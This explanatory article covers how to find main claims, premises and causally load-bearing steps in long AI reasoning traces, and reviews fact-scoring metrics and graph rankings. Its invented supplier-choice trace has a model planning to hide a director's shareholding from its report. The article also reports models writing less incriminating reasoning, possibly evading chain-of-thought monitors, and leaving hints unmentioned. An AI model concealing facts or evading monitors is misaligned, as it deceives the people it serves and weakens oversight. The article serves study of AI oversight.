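# Finding the main claims and load-bearing steps in long AI outputs and reasoning traces

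## Four meanings of "important" in a long AI output

A large language model can write thousands of words in reply to one question, much of it before the answer begins. People who check such texts, whether to find an error, audit a decision or look for signs of bad intent, rarely have time to give every sentence equal attention. To help them, researchers have built tools that rank the claims in the text, rerun the model with a sentence missing, or examine the computation inside the model. These tools often pick out different sentences, partly because "important" can mean at least four things, and a tool that measures one may not measure the others.

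### How a model produces the text

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and every token written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one, usually with some randomness. Each new token is added to the input for the next step, including any mistakes. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different texts and different answers.

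A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives a small example in which a model is asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It first tries 5 and 5, calculates that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The trace is a scratch pad, and the final answer, meant for the user, can be much shorter. Traces on hard problems get long. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a mid-sized open model's responses to ten difficult mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences.

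Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called activations, and they hold what the model has computed about that token and its context. Attention brings in the context by giving each earlier token a weight and drawing more information from tokens with larger weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel, using units called attention heads. The activations follow from the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. So anyone who feeds a partial trace back to the same model restores, in effect, its state at that point and can watch it continue.

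### One trace, four answers

The trace below is an invented example; no model wrote it. In the example, a company has asked a model to choose a supplier of insulated crates and has given it delivery records, price quotes, factory capacities and a register of outside interests held by the company's staff.

1. The company needs one supplier for next year, and the candidates are Arden, Brill and Corvane.
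2. I'll go through the delivery records first and look at prices afterwards.
3. Arden was late on 9 of its last 40 orders, Brill on 7 and Corvane on 1.
4. Corvane is clearly the most reliable of the three.
5. The contract calls for 4,000 crates a month, and Corvane's plant can make 5,000.
6. Corvane's quote is 8% above Arden's, which is acceptable given that record.
7. The purchasing director owns a share of Corvane, and the report will go down better if I leave that out.
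8. Let me check the late deliveries again: 9, 7 and 1, as before.
9. I recommend Corvane.

The final answer that reaches the company then names Corvane and cites its delivery record and its capacity.

**What does the text chiefly assert?** Sentence 9 is the main claim, meaning an assertion that the text exists to make and that a summary can't omit without misreporting the text. A careful reader can find it without knowing how the model works. But it explains almost nothing about why the model chose Corvane. If someone cut the trace off after sentence 8 and let the model continue, it would almost certainly write another sentence recommending Corvane.

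**What does the conclusion logically rest on?** Here the reader wants the premises, and the recommendation needs sentence 5. If Corvane's plant could make only 3,000 crates a month, the company should not give it the contract, however punctual it has been. Sentences 3 and 6 are also premises, and the trace leaves at least one more unstated, that last year's punctuality is a fair guide to next year's. This is ordinary argument analysis and would give the same result if a person had written the text.

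**What caused the model's answer?** Sentence 2 could affect the model's answer even though the order in which someone opens the files is no reason to buy from Corvane. Suppose we run the model 100 times from the end of sentence 2, and 90 runs end with Corvane. We then replace sentence 2 with a plan to begin with prices and run the model another 100 times. Only 35 of these runs end with Corvane, and most of the others choose Arden, which is cheaper. On these invented figures, sentence 2 is a load-bearing step, meaning that removing or changing it would change the model's answer or action. Sentence 5 might have no such effect, because the capacity figures are in the company's files. Without the sentence, the model could look them up again, or could recommend Corvane without checking.

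The premise that the argument most needs and the step that decided the outcome can therefore be different sentences. Bogdan and colleagues describe a similar difference in real traces. They distinguish planning sentences, which start the computations that lead to an answer, from sentences that carry out a necessary computation that earlier text has already made more or less inevitable. They measure a step's counterfactual importance by how much the distribution of final answers changes when the experimenter replaces the step with one of different meaning and the model regenerates the rest. Planning sentences scored highest on this measure, along with expressions of doubt and changes of course.

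Wording is a poor guide to this kind of importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similarly worded steps in one model's work on a competition geometry problem. In each, the model raises the possibility that it has made an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point A. The earlier step did not change the model's probability of reaching its eventual answer, but the later one uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

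An overseer must see sentence 7 before anything else in the trace. It is a **safety-relevant passage**, one that shows a harmful intention, plan, deception or risk, whether or not it caused the outcome. It isn't the main claim, the recommendation doesn't rest on it, and Corvane would still win if it were removed. An analyst who ranked the nine sentences by their effect on the choice of supplier would therefore put it at or near the bottom.

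Sentence 7 scores low partly because of the outcome the analyst chose to measure. If the analyst had instead measured whether the final report mentions the director's shareholding, sentence 7 might have been the most load-bearing step. Every causal measure needs an outcome, and the choice is easy to overlook. Du and colleagues make theirs explicit. They can score a step by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer, or of the answer the model gave. Neither score would detect a concealed conflict of interest. A better outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model might have left out the shareholding even without writing sentence 7. The sentence would then have had no effect, but the overseer would still want to know that the model wrote it.

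The overseer also depends on the model putting such things into words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors full records of the model's work internally, including chains of thought, but found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI warns that such models could evade its monitors, based largely on tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, a trace without a sentence 7 is weaker evidence of good conduct than it would be if models always wrote such thoughts down.

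### Faithfulness

The cause of an answer may also lie outside the trace. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Several research groups have tested it by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. In the experiments that Du and colleagues review, models often based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work in the same review found that some models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

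Suppose the company's request had said that the director hoped for Corvane, and the model had chosen Corvane for that reason. The trace could still read exactly as it does above, with every figure and premise correct. The argument would be just as good, but a reader who took it as an account of how the model decided would be wrong. So a sound argument doesn't show that the trace is faithful. A trace can also faithfully report bad reasoning.

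### What each level of access permits

What an analyst can do with the model determines which of the four questions they can investigate. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the analyst can do | What comes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Divide the text into steps, rank its claims, link claims to their grounds, ask people or another model to mark the steps that matter | The main claim, the premises, and any safety-relevant passage that the model wrote down; on causes, only informed guesses |
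| Resuming the model from a partial trace | Sample fresh continuations (rollouts), delete or rewrite a step, stop the model early and make it answer | The effect of a step on the answer |
| Full weights | Read attention and activations, block attention to a chosen sentence, compute gradients, train probes (small classifiers that read activations) | The internal route by which a step has its effect, and cheaper signals that may stand in for rollouts |

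Bogdan and colleagues worked at the second and third levels. Their resampling method requires only the ability to restart the model at any sentence, without access to its internals. Another of their methods requires the weights, because it blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and records how the model's predictions for later tokens change. But more access doesn't make every measurement more reliable. They point out that a sentence can receive a lot of attention without having caused what follows.

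### What users receive in 2026

Most users of the leading commercial models have the first level of access only to the final answer. For the reasoning trace, they get a summary or nothing.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A user who asks for it gets a summary written by a different model. The newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. The response does include the full trace, but it is encrypted, and the user passes it back unchanged on the next turn. Anthropic also blocks resumption. Its systems reject edited or rearranged reasoning in the latest reply, and Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a prefilled reply, in which the user writes the opening words and the model continues.

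OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers summaries on request. From GPT-6.2 onwards, its interface discards an encrypted piece of reasoning if the user has inserted or edited anything earlier in the conversation. An outsider therefore can't change one delivery figure in the files, hold the model's reasoning fixed, and see whether the recommendation changes. OpenAI describes discarding the reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's output.

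Users of Google's Gemini are in much the same position. In *Gemini thinking*, Google describes its thought summaries as condensed versions of the raw thoughts. It warns that the summary of a step may be empty, although an encrypted record of the reasoning always accompanies the step.

Some models do show their raw chain of thought. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's interface returns it in a field beside the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, also show theirs, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models don't for now. Downloadable weights give an analyst all three levels at once, which is one reason so much of the research on load-bearing steps uses open models. Outsiders can't readily check whether its findings carry over to closed models.

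### What a summary rules out

A summary of the supplier trace might read: "The model compared the three suppliers on price, capacity and punctuality, and concluded that Corvane's reliability justified its higher quote." This summary, also a constructed example, contains nothing false. It keeps the main claim and most of the premises, but omits the plan to hide the shareholding and the order in which the model looked at the evidence, even though that order decided the outcome. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, and this one arguably does, if "key" means central to the argument.

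The loss is most complete for the causal question. The model that answers never receives the summary, as Anthropic states for Claude, so no sentence in the summary can have influenced the answer. Deleting a sentence from the summary and checking what changes therefore doesn't test what produced the answer. Counting steps or locating where the model changed course is also unreliable, because the summariser may have merged, dropped or reordered steps.

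Some Claude models write short progress notes for the user between uses of outside tools. When summaries are switched on, these notes arrive in the same form as summarised reasoning, and Anthropic says the two can't be distinguished. The interface may also encrypt parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, leaving no readable text.

An overseer outside the company has good reason to investigate if a summary mentions a plan to conceal something. But when the summary mentions no such plan, the overseer can't tell from it whether there was no plan, the model didn't write the plan down, or the summariser left it out.

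## Dividing the text and ranking the claims it makes

Ranking the parts of a text requires first deciding what counts as a part. Researchers mostly divide finished answers into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, but tend to use larger units for reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues split their traces into sentences. Others split traces at blank lines (double newlines in the raw text) or have a second model label where each step begins.

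Sentence 7 of the supplier trace shows why the choice of unit matters: "The purchasing director owns a share of Corvane, and the report will go down better if I leave that out." An overseer ranking whole sentences would put this admission at the top. Splitting it into atomic claims gives "The purchasing director owns a share of Corvane" and "The report will go down better if it omits the director's shareholding." The ownership claim repeats an entry in the company's register and looks like background, so a ranking could put it far below the claim about omission. If sentences 5 to 8 are ranked as one paragraph, the admission shares a single rank with the capacity figures, the price and a second look at the late deliveries. A model asked to label that paragraph might well call it "comparing suppliers", which leaves out the admission.

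The unit also limits what a causal test can show. Deleting sentence 7 removes both the fact and the plan, so a change in the final report could come from either. Smaller units separate them but require more reruns. At 100 reruns per unit, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 reruns, while the same trace divided into 30 paragraphs needs 3,000. Labelled steps may follow the reasoning more closely than splitting at blank lines does, but their boundaries depend on the labelling model and its prompt. A ranking is hard to interpret if readers don't know the unit and how its boundaries were drawn.

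### Extracting claims

The usual way of splitting an answer into claims comes from fact-checking. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a response into atomic facts, checked each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, and reported the share that the source supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in response $y$, $C$ is the knowledge source, and the bracket equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. It measures precision, the share of the model's stated facts that the source supports, but not recall, the share of the facts it should have stated that it did state. As Min and colleagues point out, a model can therefore score higher by stating fewer facts or by declining to answer more often. The measure also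 assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information, and that every fact is equally important (*OpenFActScore*, 2025).

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, rejecting the assumption that every claim can be checked. It leaves out the advice, opinions and other material in long answers that no source could confirm or refute. The extraction model works through the response one sentence at a time, but it is given the whole response so that it can replace "it" or "the company" with a name and make each claim intelligible on its own. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and another model compares the claim with the search results. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and takes about 60 calls to models and search engines,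 which take roughly 100 seconds in total.

VeriScore adds a simple form of recall. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $|A|$ the number of extracted claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|A|},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$K$ is the number of correct claims that a good response should contain. In practice, this is the median number of supported claims across the responses of all the models under test. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this method as its primary measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

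Claim extraction suits answers better than traces. A filter for verifiable claims would discard sentence 2 of the supplier trace, the load-bearing plan to start with the delivery records. It would probably also discard the half of sentence 7 about leaving the shareholding out, because no search could confirm it, and keep the harmless half about who owns what.

### When every claim counts the same

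Suppose the company asks a model how many crates a month Corvane's plant can make. This time its files give the figure as 3,000. The model's answer, again invented, contains these ten claims:

| Claim | Supported by the files | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane's plant can make 5,000 crates a month | No | 4 |
| The plant has two production lines | Yes | 2 |
| The plant runs two shifts a day | Yes | 2 |
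| The plant opened in 2011 | Yes | 1 |
| The plant employs 140 people | Yes | 1 |
| The plant stands beside a rail depot | Yes | 1 |
| The crates have a foam lining | Yes | 1 |
| Each crate holds 60 litres | Yes | 1 |
| Corvane also makes pallets | Yes | 1 |
| Corvane's head office is in the same town | Yes | 1 |

The same ten verdicts give three different precision scores, depending on how the claims are weighted. Without weights, precision is 9/10, or 0.90. If the median response in the comparison has nine supported claims, recall is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.95. By this measure the answer is excellent, although it is useless to the company. With the weights in the table, the supported claims add up to 11 out of 15, and precision falls to 0.73. If the scorer counts only claims vital to the question, just the capacity claim remains and precision is 0.

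The same thing happens with real questions. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and then alter each answer in two ways, once by removing the most important piece of information and once by falsifying it. For a query asking which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer only changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence. On questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important, and precision over the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

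Removing the key fact had almost no effect on either kind of precision, because a missing claim can't be counted as wrong. A check for omissions needs a list of what the answer should have contained. When checked against such a list, the share of vital items present in the answer fell from 52.4% to 27.5% after the key fact was removed.

Wanner and colleagues also tried a simple alarm that goes off if any vital claim lacks support. On single-answer questions, it caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also went off for 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. On open-ended requests, such as a biography, it went off for 73.8% of the falsified answers and 52.7% of the unaltered ones. These texts have no agreed main point, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 of their 29 claims as vital, compared with about 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. An error among the vital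 claims was therefore likely even in an unaltered answer.

This test probably makes the method look better than it is, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to falsify and decided which claims were vital, so the result partly reflects the consistency of GPT-4o's own judgments about what mattered. The experiment clearly shows that counting all claims equally hides central errors, but it is weaker evidence that the vital labels match what a reader would choose. Wanner and colleagues don't settle where numerical weights should come from, but say that they would have to reflect users' preferences.

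### Weights from agreement between texts

An older answer to that question is the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau developed in 2004 for judging summaries. Several people summarise the same text, and each piece of content gets one point for every summary that includes it. The few pieces that everyone included form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person included form the base. The weights come from what people chose to write, so nobody has to rate importance directly.

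Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, replaced the people with three models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and the system splits their answers into claims and merges the duplicates into a "golden set". A claim found in all three answers has a weight of 4, one found in two answers has 3, and one found in a single answer has 2. The table above uses the same scale, with 1 for claims that no reference answer contains. If $w_j$ is the weight of claim $j$ in the response and $w_k$ the weight of claim $k$ in the golden set, then

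$$P_w=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{supported}}w_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{all}}w_j},\qquad R_w@\gamma=\min\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{supported}}w_j}{\sum_{k\in\text{golden}}w_k},\,1\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$, set to 1 or 0.8, can reduce how much of the golden set an answer must cover for full recall, because the set may contain more than a perfect answer needs. A weighted $F_1$ combines precision and recall as before.

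On LongFact, a set of English questions that call for long answers, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest weighted $F_1$ of nine models, 0.569 at $\gamma=1$. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision (0.908) but came last because its recall was only 0.249. On a new set of Chinese questions, the best model was QwQ-32B, at 0.592. Ning and colleagues also had two people rate the models' answers to 50 of the LongFact questions, and report a correlation of 0.701 between their ratings and the weighted $F_1$ (p = 0.036). A correlation of that size would have that p-value with nine data points, one for each model, so it seems to measure how well the score ranks models and is little evidence of how well it rates single answers. They report no corresponding correlation for an unweighted score, so it is unclear whether the weights helped.

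False claims, which a checker most needs to weight correctly, are also a problem. Reference answers that put Corvane's capacity at 3,000 don't contain the claim that it is 5,000. If the scorer matches claims by their content, the false claim has no match and its weight drops from 4 to 1. Weighted precision is then 11/12, or 0.92, slightly higher than the unweighted 0.90. The error counts heavily only if the scorer matches claims by the question they answer. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by telling GPT-4o to rank claims by importance regardless of whether they are correct.

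The recall formula can go wrong in a similar way because its numerator adds up the weights of all supported claims in the response, including those outside the golden set. In the crate example, the golden set would hold the true capacity and the claims about production lines and shifts, with a total weight of 8. If claims outside the golden set count for 1 each, the nine true claims in the answer have a total weight of 11. Recall then reaches its maximum even though the answer got the capacity wrong.

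### Vital and okay nuggets

Researchers who evaluate search systems have a related task. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and a model writes an answer from them, and the researchers check whether the answer includes the important information in those documents. Their method dates from a 2003 question-answering competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists "nuggets", which are facts specific enough that the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains them. The assessor marks a nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, and as "okay" if it is worth having but not essential.

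Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both stages. GPT-4o works through the relevant documents and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps the 20 most important. It then reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score gives credit only for full support, and only for vital nuggets:

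$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

In effect, this gives vital nuggets a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Because the nuggets come from the documents, the score can detect omissions but not false statements that the answer adds.

NIST assessors judged the answers of 45 systems to 56 queries by hand, using either nuggets they had written themselves or automatic drafts they had edited. Pradeep and colleagues compared the human and automatic rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over all queries, the fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as the human scores did, with a τ of 0.887 for the edited nuggets and 0.727 for the handwritten ones. Agreement was weaker on individual queries, where the average τ was between 0.360 and 0.539,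 depending on the nuggets and the score. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method isn't adequate for diagnosing single answers, which is what someone checking one long text needs to do.

Much of the disagreement came from writing the list. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to answers, the average τ per query rose from 0.490 to 0.662. People also labeled a smaller share of nuggets "vital" (59% of their own list, compared with 70% of GPT-4o's, on one set of 20 queries). Writing a list by hand took about two and a half hours per query, and editing a draft took about one hour.

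### Importance-weighted recall

A two-way label can't distinguish a useful detail from a trivial one. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore used graded weights. They also rejected VeriScore's $K$, because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and can't be read off from what other models happened to write. Their system retrieves documents, extracts facts from them, and asks a model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

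$$\text{imp}(f_k)=\alpha\,\tilde r_k+\beta\,\tilde s_k,\qquad \text{Rec}_w=\frac{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[f_k\text{ is covered}]}{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Corvane's true capacity, rated 5 for both relevance and salience, has an importance of 2. A fact rated 2 for relevance and 1 for salience has an importance of 0.25. An answer that covers four such facts but misses the capacity has an unweighted recall of 4/5 and a weighted recall of 1/3.

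Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two sets of general questions. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but their results support this for only two of the three sets. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. Precision was low throughout, and as low as 6.3% for one model's biographies. Most failures were claims that the retrieved documents didn't support, while a smaller share contradicted the documents, so the low figures partly reflect what the search found. Models often covered the few most important facts but were less reliable on the full set of relevant ones, a difference that can be seen with importance ratings but not from a single recall figure.

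### What models keep when they summarise

All these methods except MAD-Fact's ask a model to judge importance directly. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether such judgments are reliable by comparing what models call important with what they keep in short summaries, on the assumption that a model with less room will drop the least important material first. Thirteen models summarised 581 documents at lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, related-work sections from papers on language processing, discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

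One method tracks which information survives in a summary by using questions that most documents of one kind answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" A model answers each question from the full document, and another step splits the answer into atomic claims. A question's score for a summary is the share of those claims that a reader could infer from the summary. Questions that even very short summaries still answer count as the most salient.

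The models showed a clear order of priority. For clinical trials, even ten-word summaries tended to keep the study's focus and the condition being treated, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared at 100 words or more. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, though larger and newer models agreed more closely with GPT-4o mini. Eighteen experts and the models then rated how important each question was for a summary. The rank correlations below are averages over the four kinds of document.

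| Comparison | Average of the models | Best model | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's summaries across repeated runs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| A model's ratings across repeated runs | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| A model's ratings and its own summaries | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| A model's ratings and the experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| A model's summaries and the experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

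A consistency of 0.98 is only 0.06 above the figure in the baseline column for summaries made from randomly chosen text. That baseline is presumably high because some questions are easier than others to answer from any extract. A stricter check, on whether a model kept the same individual claims from one run to the next, gave an agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This is still high, so the models do seem to select claims consistently.

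Those habits matched the experts' views only slightly better than random summaries did (0.24 against 0.22), even though the researchers used 200-word summaries, the length that agreed best with people on average. Meetings were the exception, with several models scoring between 0.51 and 0.59 against a baseline of 0.16. The experts also agreed with each other most on meetings (0.60). On astrophysics discussions their agreement was only 0.16, so there was little shared opinion for a model to match.

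Direct ratings were an unreliable guide to what a model would keep in a summary, but they came somewhat closer to the experts' views than the summaries did. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.53, and its summaries at 0.25. Asking a strong model what matters is therefore a better way to predict what a reader would find important than looking at what it keeps in a summary, though neither is good. Stronger models also gave steadier ratings. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Rating importance to a specific question, as in the nugget method, may also be easier than rating what matters in a document generally.

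### Hedges, admissions and premises

Summaries also leave out material that matters to anyone checking a text for faults, such as the qualifications to a conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the question of what limitations an astrophysics study had noted scored 1.1 in the models' summaries, although the models themselves rated it 3.6. The experts rated it 2.3, and some of them explained that limitations belong in the full paper. Leaving limitations out of a summary may be reasonable, but a checker who used the summary to decide what to read would skip the passages that qualify the text's conclusions.

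A summary can drop small hedges without affecting its score. If "Corvane is *probably* the most reliable supplier" in a trace becomes "Corvane *is* the most reliable supplier" in the summary, an entailment test will usually count the original claim as preserved, because the stronger statement implies the weaker one. The test checks whether the summary implies the claim, not the reverse, so it detects missing content but not added confidence.

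An admission made in a single clause is even less likely to be noticed. In the salience study, a model read summaries and was told to write questions that most documents of that kind would answer. A plan to hide a shareholding, which appears in one trace and probably in no summary, would never become a question, so it would get no score at all. Weights based on reference texts would also miss the plan, because three models answering the company's question independently would have no reason to mention what another model intended to conceal, and the plan isn't in the company's files either.

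Premises can be lost when the text states them only once. The supplier trace gives the plant's capacity only in sentence 5, while Corvane's reliability comes up in sentences 3, 4, 6 and 8. A ten-word summary would be something like "Corvane recommended as the most reliable supplier, despite higher price," which leaves out the capacity. The trace's unstated premise, that Corvane will stay punctual, is even harder to find, because an extractor can't pull out a claim that the text doesn't contain. To find either premise, a reader has to start from the recommendation and work back to what it depends on.

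## Ranking sentences and steps by their place in a graph

An analyst can trace a recommendation back to its grounds by following the links between sentences. A graph represents each sentence or step as a node and each link as an edge, drawn as a line or an arrow. A centrality score measures how well connected a node is, and sorting the nodes by that score ranks the sentences or steps. This requires only the text, so the analyst doesn't need to rerun the model.

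The analyst has to decide what an edge stands for and which centrality measure to compute. An edge may mean that two sentences have similar wording, that one step depends on another, or that one argument attacks or supports another.

### Edges from similar wording

Graph rankings of sentences come from automatic summarisation. *LexRank* (Erkan and Radev, 2011) links sentences with similar wording to choose which ones to include in a summary of several news reports. The method dates from 2004, as does Mihalcea and Tarau's TextRank, which weights each link by the number of words two sentences share, adjusted for their length. LexRank turns each sentence into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and compares two lists by their cosine, which is 0 if the sentences share no words and 1 if their wording is the same. The simplest measure of a sentence's centrality is its degree, the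 number of links it has.

Degree counts every link equally. PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the 1990s to rank web pages, gives a link more weight when it comes from a node that itself scores highly:

$$PR(i)=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_{j\to i}\frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes, the sum runs over every node $j$ that links to $i$, and $L(j)$ is the number of links leaving $j$. The score of $j$ is split equally among those links. The constant $d$, usually 0.85, is the chance that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random node. A node's score is the share of time this reader spends there.

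Similarity is symmetric, so the links between sentences have no direction. On a graph like this, PageRank without the random jumps scores each sentence in proportion to its number of links, so simply counting links often produces much the same ranking. The similarity threshold for drawing a link can matter more than the choice between these two methods. In Erkan and Radev's example of eleven sentences, the most central sentence was linked to eight of the others at a threshold of 0.1, five at 0.2, and none at 0.3.

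Repetition is a bigger problem for traces than for news articles. When several news agencies report the same fact, their agreement is some evidence that the fact matters, but one model's repeated checks of the same figures don't provide independent agreement. In the supplier trace, sentence 8 repeats the late deliveries from sentence 3. Each further check of the deliveries would add a link to both sentences and none to the capacity figure in sentence 5, so after enough checks sentences 3 and 8 would outrank sentence 5. Erkan and Radev weight each link by the centrality of the sentence at the other end to address a related problem, in which the sentences of one off-topic document raise each other's scores. This weighting gives less protection when the repeated sentence is on topic.

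### Edges from dependence

A dependency edge runs from a step to a later step that uses it. In long traces, a language model usually labels these edges. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram with one node per step and an arrow from A to B if B uses information from A. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, asked the model that wrote the reasoning to list the earlier steps that each new step depended on. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds a strength and a type to each edge. One type is repetition, so an analyst could remove those edges before ranking the steps.

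Dependency edges have a direction, which can reverse the ranking. Take a five-step trace with the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 4→5, where step 5 is the answer. No arrow leaves step 5, so by the usual convention it shares its score equally among all five steps. Call the minimum score that every step receives $b$, which consists of the $(1-d)/n$ term and this equal share. With $d=0.85$:

$$PR(1)=b$$

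$$PR(2)=PR(3)=b+0.85\cdot\frac{b}{2}=1.425b$$

$$PR(4)=b+0.85\,(1.425b+1.425b)\approx 3.42b$$

$$PR(5)=b+0.85\cdot 3.42b\approx 3.91b$$

The scores must add up to 1, so $b$ is about 0.089. The table also gives the scores with every arrow reversed, so that each step passes its score back to the steps it relies on.

| Step | PageRank, arrows towards the answer | PageRank, arrows towards the premises | Degree |
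|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.386 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.171 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.171 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.306 | 0.177 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.096 | 1 |

Three reasonable ways of ranking the steps each put a different step first. Pointing the arrows towards the answer favours conclusions, which suits a search for the main claim. Reversing the arrows favours the steps that everything else rests on. Ranking by degree, the number of links a step has, favours the step where the two lines of reasoning meet.

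None of these scores can show whether steps 2 and 3 are load-bearing. Here are two invented traces that both fit the graph:

| Step | Joint premises | Independent derivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need 4,000 crates a month, at $5 each plus $1 each for delivery. | We need 4,000 crates a month, at $5 each plus $1 each for delivery. |
| 2 | The crates cost $20,000. | At $6 each with delivery, that makes $24,000. |
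| 3 | Delivery costs $4,000. | As a check, $20,000 for crates and $4,000 for delivery make $24,000. |
| 4 | The total is $24,000 a month. | The total is $24,000 a month. |
| 5 | That is within the $25,000 budget. | That is within the $25,000 budget. |

In the first trace, step 4 adds the figures from steps 2 and 3. Deleting either step leaves the total unsupported, so each is load-bearing unless the model recomputes the missing figure. In the second trace, steps 2 and 3 each give the total independently. If one is deleted, the other still supports the total, so neither is load-bearing, though deleting both would leave step 4 unsupported.

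The two traces have identical nodes and arrows, so any centrality computed from these must be the same for both. To tell the traces apart, the graph must also record whether the arrows into a step work together or are alternatives. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) records part of this. For each step, its graph stores a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it. In the first trace, the set for step 4 contains both step 2 and step 3. In the second, either step is enough alone, but the graph keeps only one set per step, so it would record one of the two derivations and treat the other as a side branch that never reaches the answer.

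### Edges from attack and support

In a debate, the useful links are often objections. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, have a language model score how strongly each argument attacks each other argument, and then let a fixed formula produce the ranking. For an argument $j$, let $\text{attack}_j$ be the sum of its attackers' current scores, each multiplied by the strength of that attack, and let $\text{defence}_j$ be the corresponding sum for its defenders. The formula moves the argument's own score towards

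$$\frac{1+\beta\cdot\text{defence}_j}{1+\alpha\cdot\text{attack}_j}$$

and repeats until the scores settle. Strong attackers increase the denominator and lower the score, while strong defenders increase the numerator and raise it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack and defence count. In the main experiments, the judges scored only attacks. An argument counted as a defender if it attacked an attacker, so giving a reason for a claim earned that claim no support.

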